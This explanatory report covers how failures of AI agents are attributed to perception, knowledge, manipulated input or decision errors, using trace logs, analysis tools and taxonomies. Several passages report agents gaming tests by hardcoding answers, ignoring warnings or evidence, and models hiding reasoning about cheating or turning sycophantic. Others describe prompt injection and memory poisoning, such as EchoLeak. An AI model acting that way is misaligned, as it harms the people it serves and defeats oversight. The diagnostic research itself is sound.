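# Attributing AI agent failures to perception, knowledge, manipulation and decision errors

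## The four kinds of failure and where the division comes from

Failure attribution means finding out why an AI agent failed at a task. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on the world outside it, such as by searching the web, editing files or moving money, usually with a language model choosing each action. When an agent fails, the people responsible for it can seldom tell from the result alone what to change. The agent may have misread something, lacked a piece of knowledge, acted on information that an attacker had altered, or had everything it needed and chosen badly. Researchers separate these causes because each one calls for a different repair.

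### Agents, runs, traces and steps

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers surround it with a program, the scaffold, which passes it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Anyone who evaluates an agent therefore evaluates the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final result. Its stored record, the trace, consists of numbered steps, each usually one turn of the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists what a step contains, namely the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the concrete action, and the observation returned by the environment. An agent that fixes a reported problem in a software project often needs more than 40 steps, and a flaw in an early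 step may become visible only at the end.

Most tests reduce all of this to a pass or a fail. A grader, typically a small program, compares the final state of the environment with what the task required. This is useful because the grade doesn't depend on the agent's own report. If a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation. The drawback is that very different runs get the same mark.

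*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) breaks one such score into parts. The agents in that study ran a simulator and then picked an answer from several options. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, the researchers measured how often the agent's own simulations produced the correct value (p), how often the agent then saw that value (s), and how often it answered with the value after seeing it (c). Accuracy equals p × s × c, plus the share of answers that were right without the value in view, which were guesses or nearest-option picks. Before counting those answers, a hypothetical agent with p = 0.9, s = 0.9 and c = 0.6 reaches about 49%, and so does one with p = 0.6, s = 0.9 and c = 0.9. The first agent usually produces and sees the right value but often fails to answer with it, while the second often fails to produce it. A developer who saw only the two scores would have no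 reason to treat the agents differently.

Passes can mislead as well. *AgentLens* (2026) examined coding agents for "lucky" passes, in which an agent stumbled on a working fix after repeated, poorly connected attempts, or made a partial fix that passed because the visible tests were too weak. The model Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its tasks, with a lucky rate of 18.7%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an automated reading of traces and found agents that had written plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests.

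### One invoice, paid wrongly in four ways

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A paper merchant sends a scanned invoice for £1,870 and a £200 credit note for damaged stock. The agent should pay £1,670 into the merchant's account.

Suppose the 8 in the scan is faint and the agent takes it for a 3. It deducts the credit note correctly and pays £1,170. This is a perception error, because the agent's input contained the genuine information it needed, but the agent missed it or mistook it for something else. A sharper scan would help, as would separate software that rereads every total.

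Now suppose the agent reads both documents correctly but does not know that a credit note reduces the amount due, so it pays £1,870. This is a knowledge error, in which the agent reads its input correctly but lacks a fact, rule or skill that the task requires. Adding a line about credit notes to the agent's instructions would probably prevent the error, but sharper scans would not.

A fraudster may instead have broken into the merchant's email and replaced the bank details on the invoice. The agent reads the page accurately, gets the sum right and sends £1,670 to the fraudster. The cause is manipulated input, meaning that someone altered or planted content in what the agent read, and this changed what it did. The company needs a register of verified account numbers that no incoming document can overwrite; teaching the agent more bookkeeping would not help.

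Finally, suppose nobody has tampered with anything, but the payment system warns the agent that the invoice lists more boxes than the warehouse received. Company policy is to hold such payments. The agent restates the policy in its written reasoning and then pays anyway. This is a decision error, because the agent had the information and knowledge it needed but chose a worse action than another available to it. Repeating the policy in the instructions is unlikely to help much, since the agent already knew it. The company would do better to make the payment tool refuse any invoice with an open warning, or to have the model's developer train the model on similar cases.

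Current agents do behave like the one that ignored the warning. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on their own earlier work, reports that in many failures the agent's session already contained evidence of the defect, but the agent explained it away or stopped anyway. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents that work with maps and places, uses the term "decision inertia" for a similar failure, in which the agent recognises that a change in the world has invalidated its earlier decision but keeps to it.

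A grader would mark all four payments as failures. It might also fail a correct payment, for instance if it accepted only "1670.00" and the agent had recorded "1,670". This would be an outside fault, meaning a failure caused by the task, the grader, a tool or the environment rather than by the agent or an attacker. Such faults can dominate a score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the whole gap can't be attributed to grading errors, but a developer who had read the 42% as a lack of ability would have tried to fix the wrong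 thing.

Outside faults and agent errors can also occur in the same run. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) always classifies a broken environment, wrong grader, bad tool or dropped instruction as a fault outside the model, even if the agent also made mistakes while trying to recover. Without this rule, it is easy to blame the agent, because its clumsy recovery is usually the most visible part of the trace.

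### Pilots and reactor crews

The division predates AI agents and comes mainly from the study of human error in aviation, where investigators had long used the label "pilot error", which was too broad to act on. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, compared using it to telling patients that they are sick without looking for the illness. They based their scheme, HFACS, on more than 300 naval aviation accidents. It has four levels: unsafe acts by the crew, preconditions for those acts (such as fatigue), unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

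At the level of unsafe acts, HFACS distinguishes three types of error:

- **Skill-based errors** occur in practised behaviour that needs little conscious thought. A pilot omits a checklist item, lets the visual scan of the instruments break down, or handles the aircraft with poor technique.
- **Decision errors** occur when the pilot does what he or she intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation.
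- **Perceptual errors** occur when the pilot's picture of the world differs from reality, for example when the pilot misjudges altitude at night. The illusion itself does not count as the error; the pilot's mistaken response to it does.

Alongside errors, HFACS has a category of violations, for wilful disregard of the rules.

Decision errors in HFACS cover people who "either did not have the appropriate knowledge or just simply chose poorly". The missing credit-note rule and a bad choice between known options would thus share a label, although only the first calls for instruction. The four-cause division separates them. HFACS also treats a knowing breach of a rule as a violation rather than an error, so a human clerk's decision to pay despite the warning would fall outside its error types. For agents, the four-cause division classes such cases as decision errors, which avoids having to establish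 whether a model can be wilful.

Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues (2005), in *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, applied the scheme to 14,436 accidents in the United States. Pilots coded the accidents and agreed on more than 85% of classifications. Skill-based errors appeared in 79.2% of the accidents, decision errors in 29.7%, violations in 13.7% and perceptual errors in 5.7%. These shares add up to more than 100% because one accident could have several labels. In the study's example, a pilot without an instrument rating takes off into a forecast thunderstorm (a decision error), flies on into cloud where he is not authorised to go (a violation), becomes disoriented and misjudges the aircraft's attitude (a perceptual error), and loses control (a skill-based error). The proportions describe pilots and are no guide to agents, but the overlap between labels recurs in every scheme for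 agents.

Before coding the accidents, Wiegmann and colleagues excluded all those that investigators had attributed to sabotage, suicide or criminal activity, so their categories don't cover manipulation. That made sense for a study of honest mistakes by aircrew, but an agent that reads web pages and email from strangers can also be attacked. Anyone who applies the aviation categories to such an agent has to add one for manipulation.

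The division also has roots in nuclear power. In *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) set out a method for estimating how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a required response. They sorted the crew's mental work into five functions: detection (noticing stimuli and problems), understanding (making sense of the situation), decision-making (planning what to do), action execution (carrying out the plan and monitoring its effect) and teamwork. From these they derived more specific failure modes, some of which closely resemble the invoice stories. They list "Data Misleading or not Available", "Critical Data Misperceived" and "Critical Data Dismissed/Discounted" as separate modes.

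Xing and colleagues wanted to count each possible failure only once, so their failure modes must not overlap. They concede that this requires artificial boundaries, because most mental tasks depend on the ones before them. A crew that misreads a gauge will also misunderstand the plant and choose the wrong procedure, and the whole sequence is counted as a misreading only by convention.

### The same ideas applied to AI agents

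*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies these methods to AI. It sorts the factors that contribute to incidents, defined as events in which the use of an agent leads to harm, into three groups. System factors are development and design choices that stay the same wherever the agent works, such as training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the task definition, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in the agent's own functioning. They are the most direct causes of harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

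For cognitive errors the framework follows the nuclear scheme, without teamwork and with detection renamed observation. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four functions with a coding assistant that has to add the payment service Stripe to a web application:

- **Observation:** the assistant overlooks an endpoint that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it does not grasp what a subscription plan entails, and so fails to realise that it must write code to bill customers repeatedly.
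- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details although Stripe supplies ready-made elements with a lower security risk.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out proper error handling as it writes the code.

The four causes in the invoice example line up with the older schemes and with this framework only roughly:

| Cause | HFACS (pilots) | IDHEAS (reactor crews) | Framework for AI agents |
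|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Perceptual error, or skill-based error after a lapse of attention | Detection | Observation, sometimes understanding |
| Knowledge error | Decision error, or skill-based error where technique was poor | Understanding, decision-making or action execution | Understanding, decision-making or action execution, often with a system factor behind it |
| Manipulated input | No category | Closest match: "Data Misleading or not Available" | Contextual factor |
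| Decision error | Decision error or violation | Decision-making | Decision-making |
| Outside fault | Environmental factors, in the 2005 version | Closest match: "Data Misleading or not Available" | Contextual factor, or system factor if the scaffold is to blame |

Knowledge errors fit the framework for agents worst, because it has no category for missing knowledge among its cognitive errors. It lists gaps in the content of training data as a system factor, and such a gap then appears as a failure to understand, decide or act. The misread digit is also a borderline case, since Ezell and colleagues place failing to notice information under observation but misinterpreting it under understanding.

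Manipulated input is something that happened to the agent's surroundings, while perception, knowledge and decision errors are flaws in how the agent functioned. A failure can therefore involve both, and an investigator who has found an attack has not ruled out an error. In the example of the altered bank details, the fraud may be the whole explanation if the agent had no means of checking the account number. But if the agent had opened a file containing the verified number, the fraud and a perception error both contributed, and preventing either might have saved the money. The same holds for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, for example, public information was not enough to tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the planted commands as malicious or had recognised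 them and complied.

Ezell and colleagues see this overlap as useful because different people can act on different factors. The developer can filter what reaches the model, and the company that deploys the agent can block untrusted sites. Ezell and colleagues also accept that it is sometimes unclear whether a factor belongs to the system or the context, and they advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

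Terms such as "understanding" and "decision" can suggest more than the framework claims. Ezell and colleagues warn that they do not assume agents have human-like cognition, or that an agent's behaviour divides neatly into their four functions. They use cognitive errors as an analytic category for describing observable flaws and suggesting hypotheses "without implying a human-like mental state". For example, they class it as a failure of understanding when a model refuses a malicious request in plain English but complies when the same request arrives in base-64, a simple text encoding. The label fits the behaviour and suggests further tests, such as putting the request in another language, but it does not establish what happened inside the model. The same caution applies to the agent that "knew" the payment policy, because the evidence for its knowledge is a sentence in its written reasoning,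 and such reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

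## Recording a run so that its failure can be explained

An investigator can tell the four causes apart only if the scaffold saved the right information during the run. Suppose the invoice agent sent £1,670 to the wrong account, and the company kept only the payment record and the agent's closing message. Those two records would not show whether the agent misread a digit, a fraudster replaced the account number, the supplier database returned another firm's details, or the agent ignored a warning.

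### What to store

Ezell and colleagues match the factors behind an incident to the information that helps identify them. They group this information into activity logs (the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component), system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The table below starts from their list, and the last column adds how each item helps distinguish the four causes from one another and from outside faults.

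| Item to store | Factors it helps to identify, according to Ezell and colleagues | What an investigator can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call, including prompts, web pages and screenshots | Contextual, for user prompts and external information | Perception error: whether the information was in front of the agent at all |
| Tool outputs and error messages as the tool returned them | Contextual | Manipulated input or outside fault: whether the content was already wrong when it arrived |
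| Reasoning text | System, contextual and cognitive | Decision error: whether the agent had noticed the fact and knew the rule |
| Instructions for using the tools | Contextual | Knowledge error: whether the agent had access to the rule |
| State of the tools and environment before, during and after use | Contextual | Outside fault: whether a correct action failed to take effect |
| Versions, settings and change logs | System for change logs; all three for versions and settings, mainly for reconstruction | Knowledge error or outside fault: whether an update introduced the problem |
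| Access to the same model and scaffold, with a saved state to resume from | All three, mainly for reconstruction | Any cause that only a re-run can test |

To recognise a perception error, an investigator needs both the agent's input and its response. For an agent that works from screenshots, this means keeping the images at the resolution the model received, because a written description of the screen will not show whether a digit was legible. Ezell and colleagues mark user prompts and external information as unhelpful for identifying cognitive errors, which is too strict for the four-cause division.

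The scaffold may also shorten or reformat what a tool returns before the model sees it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. An investigator who had only the terminal's full output would conclude that the agent had overlooked a message. Comparing that output with the model's input would show that the fault was outside the model. The logs should therefore cover each component separately, including filters and the code that parses the model's output.

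The record should also include tool errors. In another of their examples, a customer support agent normally looks up a user's order history, but a request limit sometimes blocks the lookup and the agent gives generic advice instead. Without the error message, this looks like a poor decision. Other facts never reach the model. For instance, browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

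The reasoning text is the best evidence for telling knowledge errors from decision errors. An agent that pays an invoice it should have held takes the same action whether it did not know the policy or knew it and disregarded it. Training can make this evidence less reliable. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating on their tasks can lead them to hide the behaviour. The agent's instructions are a useful check. If the policy was in the prompt, the agent probably overlooked or disregarded it, and a knowledge error is less likely.

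Change logs help explain failures that affect many runs at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The conversations alone would not have shown which changes to examine.

Explaining an attack requires most of these records. To find out why Microsoft's Copilot followed the planted instructions in the EchoLeak attack, Ezell and colleagues would want the email that Copilot processed, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. They would also want documentation of Microsoft's defences and of the later patch.

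Even a well-designed log can have gaps. One of Google's logging plugins for agents counts the events it fails to store, so that developers can monitor the losses. Without such a count, an investigator who finds no tool result in a trace can't tell whether the tool returned nothing or the logger dropped the record.

### Full and partial traces compared

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse diagnosis gets when part of the record is missing. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a coordinator that directs a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. A program between each system and its language model captured every request and response, and the tool interactions that followed. Chen and colleagues also stored metadata, including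 the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code.

Human experts named the component responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became inevitable. They agreed more on the component than on the step. The researchers then tested judges, which are language models that read a trace and name the faulty step or the cause. The results below come from a judge that had the correct answer to the task and could search the trace and open parts of it as needed.

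| What the judge could see | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in identifying the step where the run failed. That figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Even with the full trace, the judge named the wrong step in about seven out of ten cases. Complete records are therefore necessary for good diagnosis but not sufficient.

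The researchers say the loss occurs because an output-only trace shows the order in which components acted but not the information each one had. An investigator therefore can't tell whether a component received bad information or reasoned badly about good information. This is close to the distinction between a decision error and either manipulated input or an outside fault. However, the benchmark tests only how well one can locate a failure in a run, so its figures don't measure how well anyone can identify the cause.

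Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failures that records agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures from the logs. For one failure, Chen's team re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity.

TraceElephant includes a runnable copy of each system, so a judge can resume a run from a suspected step and test what changes. This raised accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain from a method that mostly replayed single steps. To resume a run, the investigator needs the text of the earlier steps and must also restore the state the agent's actions had produced, such as edited files or a placed order. Otherwise, the second attempt will start from a different situation.

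### How trace-reading software works

A single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to the research lab Transluce. Transluce makes Docent, a program for reading these transcripts, and other developers have built similar software. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect Scout in close cooperation with the company Meridian Labs. Researchers at University College London made Annotrace. Google has published the code of AQuA (Ambient Quality Agent), which analyses agents that customers already use.

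The first step is to convert traces into a common format. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Scout can import traces from several sources, including the coding agent Claude Code and logging services such as LangSmith. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters for six formats. Each adapter looks for a marker unique to its format, so the user does not need to know which format a file uses. Docent represents a run as one or more transcripts of messages from the system, the user, the model and the tools. It does not yet support images, audio or video, according to the documentation that includes Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, so an investigator who suspects that an agent misread a screenshot has to examine the image elsewhere.

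The software then has to divide the trace into units small enough to judge. Logging services often call these units spans. One span can contain others, for example when an agent delegates a question to a second agent that makes several searches. Annotrace preserves this nesting. If a format stores a worker agent's whole activity as one block of text, Annotrace can separate it into cycles of thinking, action and response.

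Huang and colleagues use a run in which several agents answered a trivia question to show why the size of the unit matters. A coordinating agent asked a worker whether a man called Bill McCutcheon was an actor. In its third cycle, the worker reasoned that he was a software engineer but answered "yes". The run's final answer was correct, and only someone who compares the worker's reasoning with its reply would see the contradiction.

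For a large collection of runs, the next task is to search for failures and group similar ones. Docent does this through a plan, which a coding agent writes as a program and the user can inspect:

1. A database query selects the runs, for instance all those that failed.
2. A language model reads each run separately and summarises the agent's mistakes.
3. Another query gathers the summaries, and a further model call sorts them into groups.
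4. The user can divide a group again until it points to a specific repair.

Users can apply the same method to look for faults outside the agent. In one of Transluce's examples, the user selects failed runs, searches them for problems in the agent's environment and groups the results. By default, Docent shows the model the messages but not the metadata, so users who want the model to consider scores or settings have to include them.

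Scout uses scanners, small programs that examine each trace for something the user has specified. Some search for a fixed pattern, while others ask a language model a question. Meridian Labs explains that the simplest scanner is a prompt that looks for a yes-or-no condition, but a scanner can also return a number or a category.

To compare runs, investigators need answers in a fixed form. They usually work from a codebook, a written list of failure categories with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. In Annotrace the codebook is a set of questions with fixed answers, and one question can depend on another. For example, "what went wrong?" might appear only for steps that the annotator has marked as critical. A model can read ten randomly chosen runs and propose up to three questions with up to four labels each, which the user then edits. The model can also answer the questions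 for a run before the annotator does. Annotrace records who gave each answer and never overwrites a person's answer with a model's.

Finally, the user needs to be able to find the evidence behind a label. Docent can make the model cite passages in the trace. Transluce cautions that each part of a plan can cite only the material passed directly into it. A summary built from earlier summaries may therefore cite those summaries instead of the original runs, and the user has to follow the plan backwards to check it.

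Transluce also warns that language models are more likely to invent an answer when a question depends on data outside the collection. A model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even if no valid one exists, so Transluce advises treating such comparisons as a source of hypotheses. If an investigator's trace is incomplete, the model may invent a plausible cause to fill the gap.

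### How far the tools have been tested

Huang and colleagues tested whether Annotrace could divide 40 runs the same way as an earlier project that had used purpose-built software. Annotrace reproduced all 235 of that project's annotation units. This shows that the import works for that format and that researchers can reuse the older labels, but the test did not check whether any label is correct. In a second test, two models labelled six runs and agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The sample is tiny, and two models can agree on the same mistake. The user still chooses the categories and decides the final labels.

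Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* reports that Anthropic used Docent in work on aligning its Claude 4 models, and that Transluce used it to investigate why one version of OpenAI's Codex scored worse than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal. These cases suggest that the software is useful on real collections, but they don't give an error rate. Users can estimate one by uploading human labels and comparing the model's answers with them.

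Scout's users have to do the same job, since its accuracy depends on the scanner they write. Meridian Labs recommends trying a scanner on part of the data, refining its definition and then validating it more formally. Scout can compare a scanner's results with human-labelled examples if someone supplies them.

AQuA looks for recurring failures and uses a saved copy of the agent's source code to investigate their causes. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a replay of 32 sessions after developers changed the agent's prompts. The number of sessions in which the agent bypassed seat selection fell from 15 to two, and the number in which it omitted dietary preferences fell from seven to zero. Drops this large suggest that the old prompts contributed to the failures, but they do not show how often AQuA identifies the right cause. They also do not show whether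 the agent lacked a rule or disregarded one, because clearer instructions might help in either case.

### Privacy and storage

The most informative records are often the most sensitive. An invoice agent's trace contains suppliers' bank details, and an email assistant's may contain private correspondence. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, and that developers keep the complete logs and give investigators access on request.

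Redaction can remove the evidence needed to explain a failure. If the company blacks out every account number, an investigator can't see that the number on the invoice differs from the one in the verified register. Replacing each number with a consistent code would preserve that comparison, but the investigator still couldn't see that the agent had misread a digit.

Storage costs and privacy also limit how long developers keep traces. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar initial period that developers can extend if an incident needs investigation. Under a 30-day limit, if a company learned of a misdirected payment after six weeks, the trace would already be deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing traces for longer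 from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases or helps with financial decisions.

Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues accept this limitation but note that strict eligibility rules for such agreements could reduce certain incidents, such as misuse.

Developers also lack some relevant information, because users control the agent's permissions and the software on their own machines. Ezell and colleagues propose asking users to share these details voluntarily, as many software packages already do after a crash. For a severe incident, investigators may need the scaffold's code or access to the model's internals to reconstruct what happened. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access programmes for this, for example by letting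 investigators work with the model on the developer's premises.

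## Setting the categories and the rules for borderline cases

Even a complete trace leads to a poor diagnosis if the labels don't fit the failure. If the codebook for the invoice agent offers only "planning error" and "tool error", an annotator can't record that a fraudster altered the bank details. Whoever writes the codebook has to decide where its categories come from, how many one run can receive, and what annotators should do when two seem to fit.

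### Categories fixed in advance and categories drawn from traces

Some researchers fix the categories before they read any traces, as aviation investigators do when they code accidents with HFACS. *NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of error for agents that operate apps through a screen. A knowledge deficit is a lack of knowledge about the domain or procedure. A perceptual error is a failure to extract information from the screen despite a correct intention, and an operational error is an imprecise action after correct perception. Fixed categories make it easy to compare agents, and each category can correspond to a repair, but annotators have to force unanticipated failures into the nearest category.

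The alternative is open coding, in which annotators read traces without a prepared list, describe each failure they see and gradually group the descriptions. They stop at saturation, the point where further traces add no new kinds of failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build MAST, a taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together. Six experts examined 150 traces from five such systems and spent more than 20 hours each on the work. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they had 14 failure modes in three categories:

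- **System design issues** include ignoring task requirements, repeating steps and failing to recognise that the task is complete.
- **Inter-agent misalignment** includes withholding information from another agent and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- **Task verification** covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

Saturation applies only to the kinds of system the annotators sampled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context. Several of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as agents never discovering a capability that another agent has. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, can't occur in these systems because they require a shared process.

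Open coding also tends to name failures by their visible behaviour, which can have different causes. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, information is missing, but one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it. They also suggest that agents may disobey a task specification because of the system's design, a poor prompt from the user, or the limits of the model. When they improved the role descriptions in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and the same user prompt. A developer who took "disobeyed the specification" to mean a flaw in the model would have missed that fix.

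### One label or several

A long run usually contains more than one mistake. In *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of annotated traces, experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or almost six per trace. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also allows one sample to be assigned several of its six error categories. Multiple labels record combinations of causes, but they don't show which mistake a developer should fix first, and some of the labeled errors may not have affected the result.

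If each failure gets only one label, the annotator has to choose among the possible causes. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has annotators label the earliest dominant cause that prevented the agent from completing the task. It also provides an "other / unresolved" label for traces in which the annotator can't separate the possible causes. Without that option, annotators would have to guess, and their guesses would be counted the same as well-supported labels.

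Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, gave one label to each of 204 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. Annotators chose among five categories by asking a question about each:

- **Perception:** did the agent misunderstand what was visible?
- **Grounding and interaction:** did it know the intended operation but perform it on the wrong target or in the wrong way?
- **Task reasoning and control:** did it choose, keep or revise the wrong plan?
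- **External or system:** did the environment, a tool or the benchmark prevent otherwise valid progress?
- **Others:** does the failure fall outside the other four?

Task reasoning and control accounted for 110 of the 204 runs. The scheme has no category for missing knowledge, so these runs probably include knowledge errors, and decision errors in the four-cause sense may not make up more than half of the failures.

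Annotators can avoid much of this trade-off by recording one primary cause for each failure and listing contributing causes separately. The percentages for primary causes then add up to 100%, and researchers can still study which causes occur together.

### Published schemes and the four causes

Published schemes classify failures in different ways. *AgentDebug* introduces AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts errors by the agent module where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analyses about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures by where the agent's control of the task broke down and links each type to a skill, such as keeping track of the current state or following a policy. *AgentRx* (2026) includes both symptoms and causes among its categories, which it defines through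 checklist questions.

The table approximately matches these six schemes to the four causes and outside faults. It leaves out the column for manipulated input because none of the schemes has a category for it. A dash means the scheme has no clear category for that cause.

| Scheme | Splits by | Perception error | Knowledge error | Decision error | Outside fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Symptom, grouped by stage and type of design problem | Ignored another agent's input, in part | – | Reasoning-action mismatch, premature termination | Poor instructions, under system design issues |
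| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Module | Memory or reflection, in part | – | Planning, action | System-level operations |
| TRACE | Stage of control | Monitoring failures, in part | – | Action–plan failures | – |
| AgentRx | Symptom and cause | Misinterpretation of tool output | – | Plan adherence failure | Intent not supported, system failure |
| TRAIL | Type of activity | Tool output misinterpretation | – | Goal deviation, task orchestration errors | System execution errors |
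| NaturalGAIA | Cause | Perceptual error | Knowledge deficit | – | – |

Only NaturalGAIA has a category for missing knowledge. The others probably omit it because missing knowledge leaves little direct evidence in a trace, where it usually looks like a bad plan or an invalid action. However, NaturalGAIA has no category for an agent that perceives the screen correctly and knows the procedure but chooses badly.

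*LumiMAS* (2025) maps two attacks, planted instructions and poisoned memory, onto existing modes in MAST, which has no category for attacks. Both attacks can appear as "task derailment", but so can an ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents information. A developer who counted derailments would therefore not know whether to filter incoming content or improve the model.

### Recording the source of a failure separately

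Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, divide the diagnosis among four labels:

- **Source** is agentic if the agent's avoidable behaviour was responsible, non-agentic if external conditions were, and mixed if both contributed or the evidence doesn't favour either.
- **Type** is one of 65 specific mechanisms, such as tool misuse.
- **Stage** is the part of the process: the model and its training, interpreting the goal, planning, execution, or composing the final response.
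- **Capability** is the function involved: perception, learning (which includes knowledge and memory), reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation, or interaction with people and other agents.

Li and colleagues drew their first categories from 397 failure records in research papers. They then tested the categories on 1,196 records from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. They merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause or remedy. They added a new type only when several GitHub records fit no existing type. After every change, they recoded the earlier records.

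In a pilot, annotators agreed only moderately, largely because of borderline cases, so Li and colleagues tightened the rules. Annotators assign a failure to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered the run. If the evidence doesn't show this, they assign it to the stage where the defect first became visible. For example, choosing the wrong tool in a plan is a planning failure, while calling the right tool with malformed arguments is an execution failure. Under the rules for capability, a wrong choice of algorithm falls under reasoning, a malformed command under actuation, lost context under learning, and repeated failed retries under self-regulation. Annotators use the most specific type the evidence supports, or a general label if the evidence establishes only the source.

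Their example of a failed tool call during execution shows why they record the source separately:

- If the agent invents an incorrect argument, the source is agentic and the type is tool misuse.
- If the request is valid but the external service is unavailable, the source is non-agentic and the type is external API or tool failure.
- If the tool returns a malformed response and the agent fails to check it, the source may be mixed.

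The developer would change the agent in the first case, deal with the service in the second, and perhaps do both in the third. Li and colleagues checked whether real repairs follow this pattern by inspecting 50 records of actions that failed during execution. They found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent and four of the seven agentic ones inside it. The result fits the scheme, but 17 cases can't show that the labels lead to better repairs.

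The source label does not separate all four causes. The agentic label applies to an invented argument whether the agent misread the documentation, had never learned the format, or guessed although the correct value was in view. The non-agentic label likewise covers both a service that broke down and one that an attacker tampered with.

The two collections of records differ sharply:

| Share of records | Research papers (397) | GitHub (1,196) |
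|---|---|---|
| Perception interpretation failure | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Tool misuse | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| External API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| All failures at the execution stage | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Of the GitHub records, 51.7% are agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. Li and colleagues don't compare these shares with those for the papers, because a model supplied some of the papers' source labels and people checked only a sample.

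Deployed agents may misread their input more often than developers' reports suggest. Developers report the failures they notice, and a misread digit that may lead to a plausible payment is harder to notice than an unavailable service, which produces an error message. The GitHub search included terms such as "timeout" and "crash", which favour failures that produce visible errors. Academics choose which failures to study and may favour those that reveal something about the model. Li and colleagues checked whether a few large software projects were responsible for the contrast between the two collections. The gap at the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when they reweighted the projects or excluded the ten largest. This shows that the collections do differ, but not how much of the difference comes from which failures occur and how much from which ones people report.

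The tiny share of mixed failures may be an undercount. Before anyone assigned labels, a language model split each GitHub report into records with one fault each, which makes counting easier but may separate causes that acted together.

Li and colleagues tested the finished scheme's coverage on 69 failures from later papers, and all but one fitted an existing type. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub records belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. However, MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, and the scheme's broader coverage does not make its labels more accurate.

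### What a fixed order of questions costs

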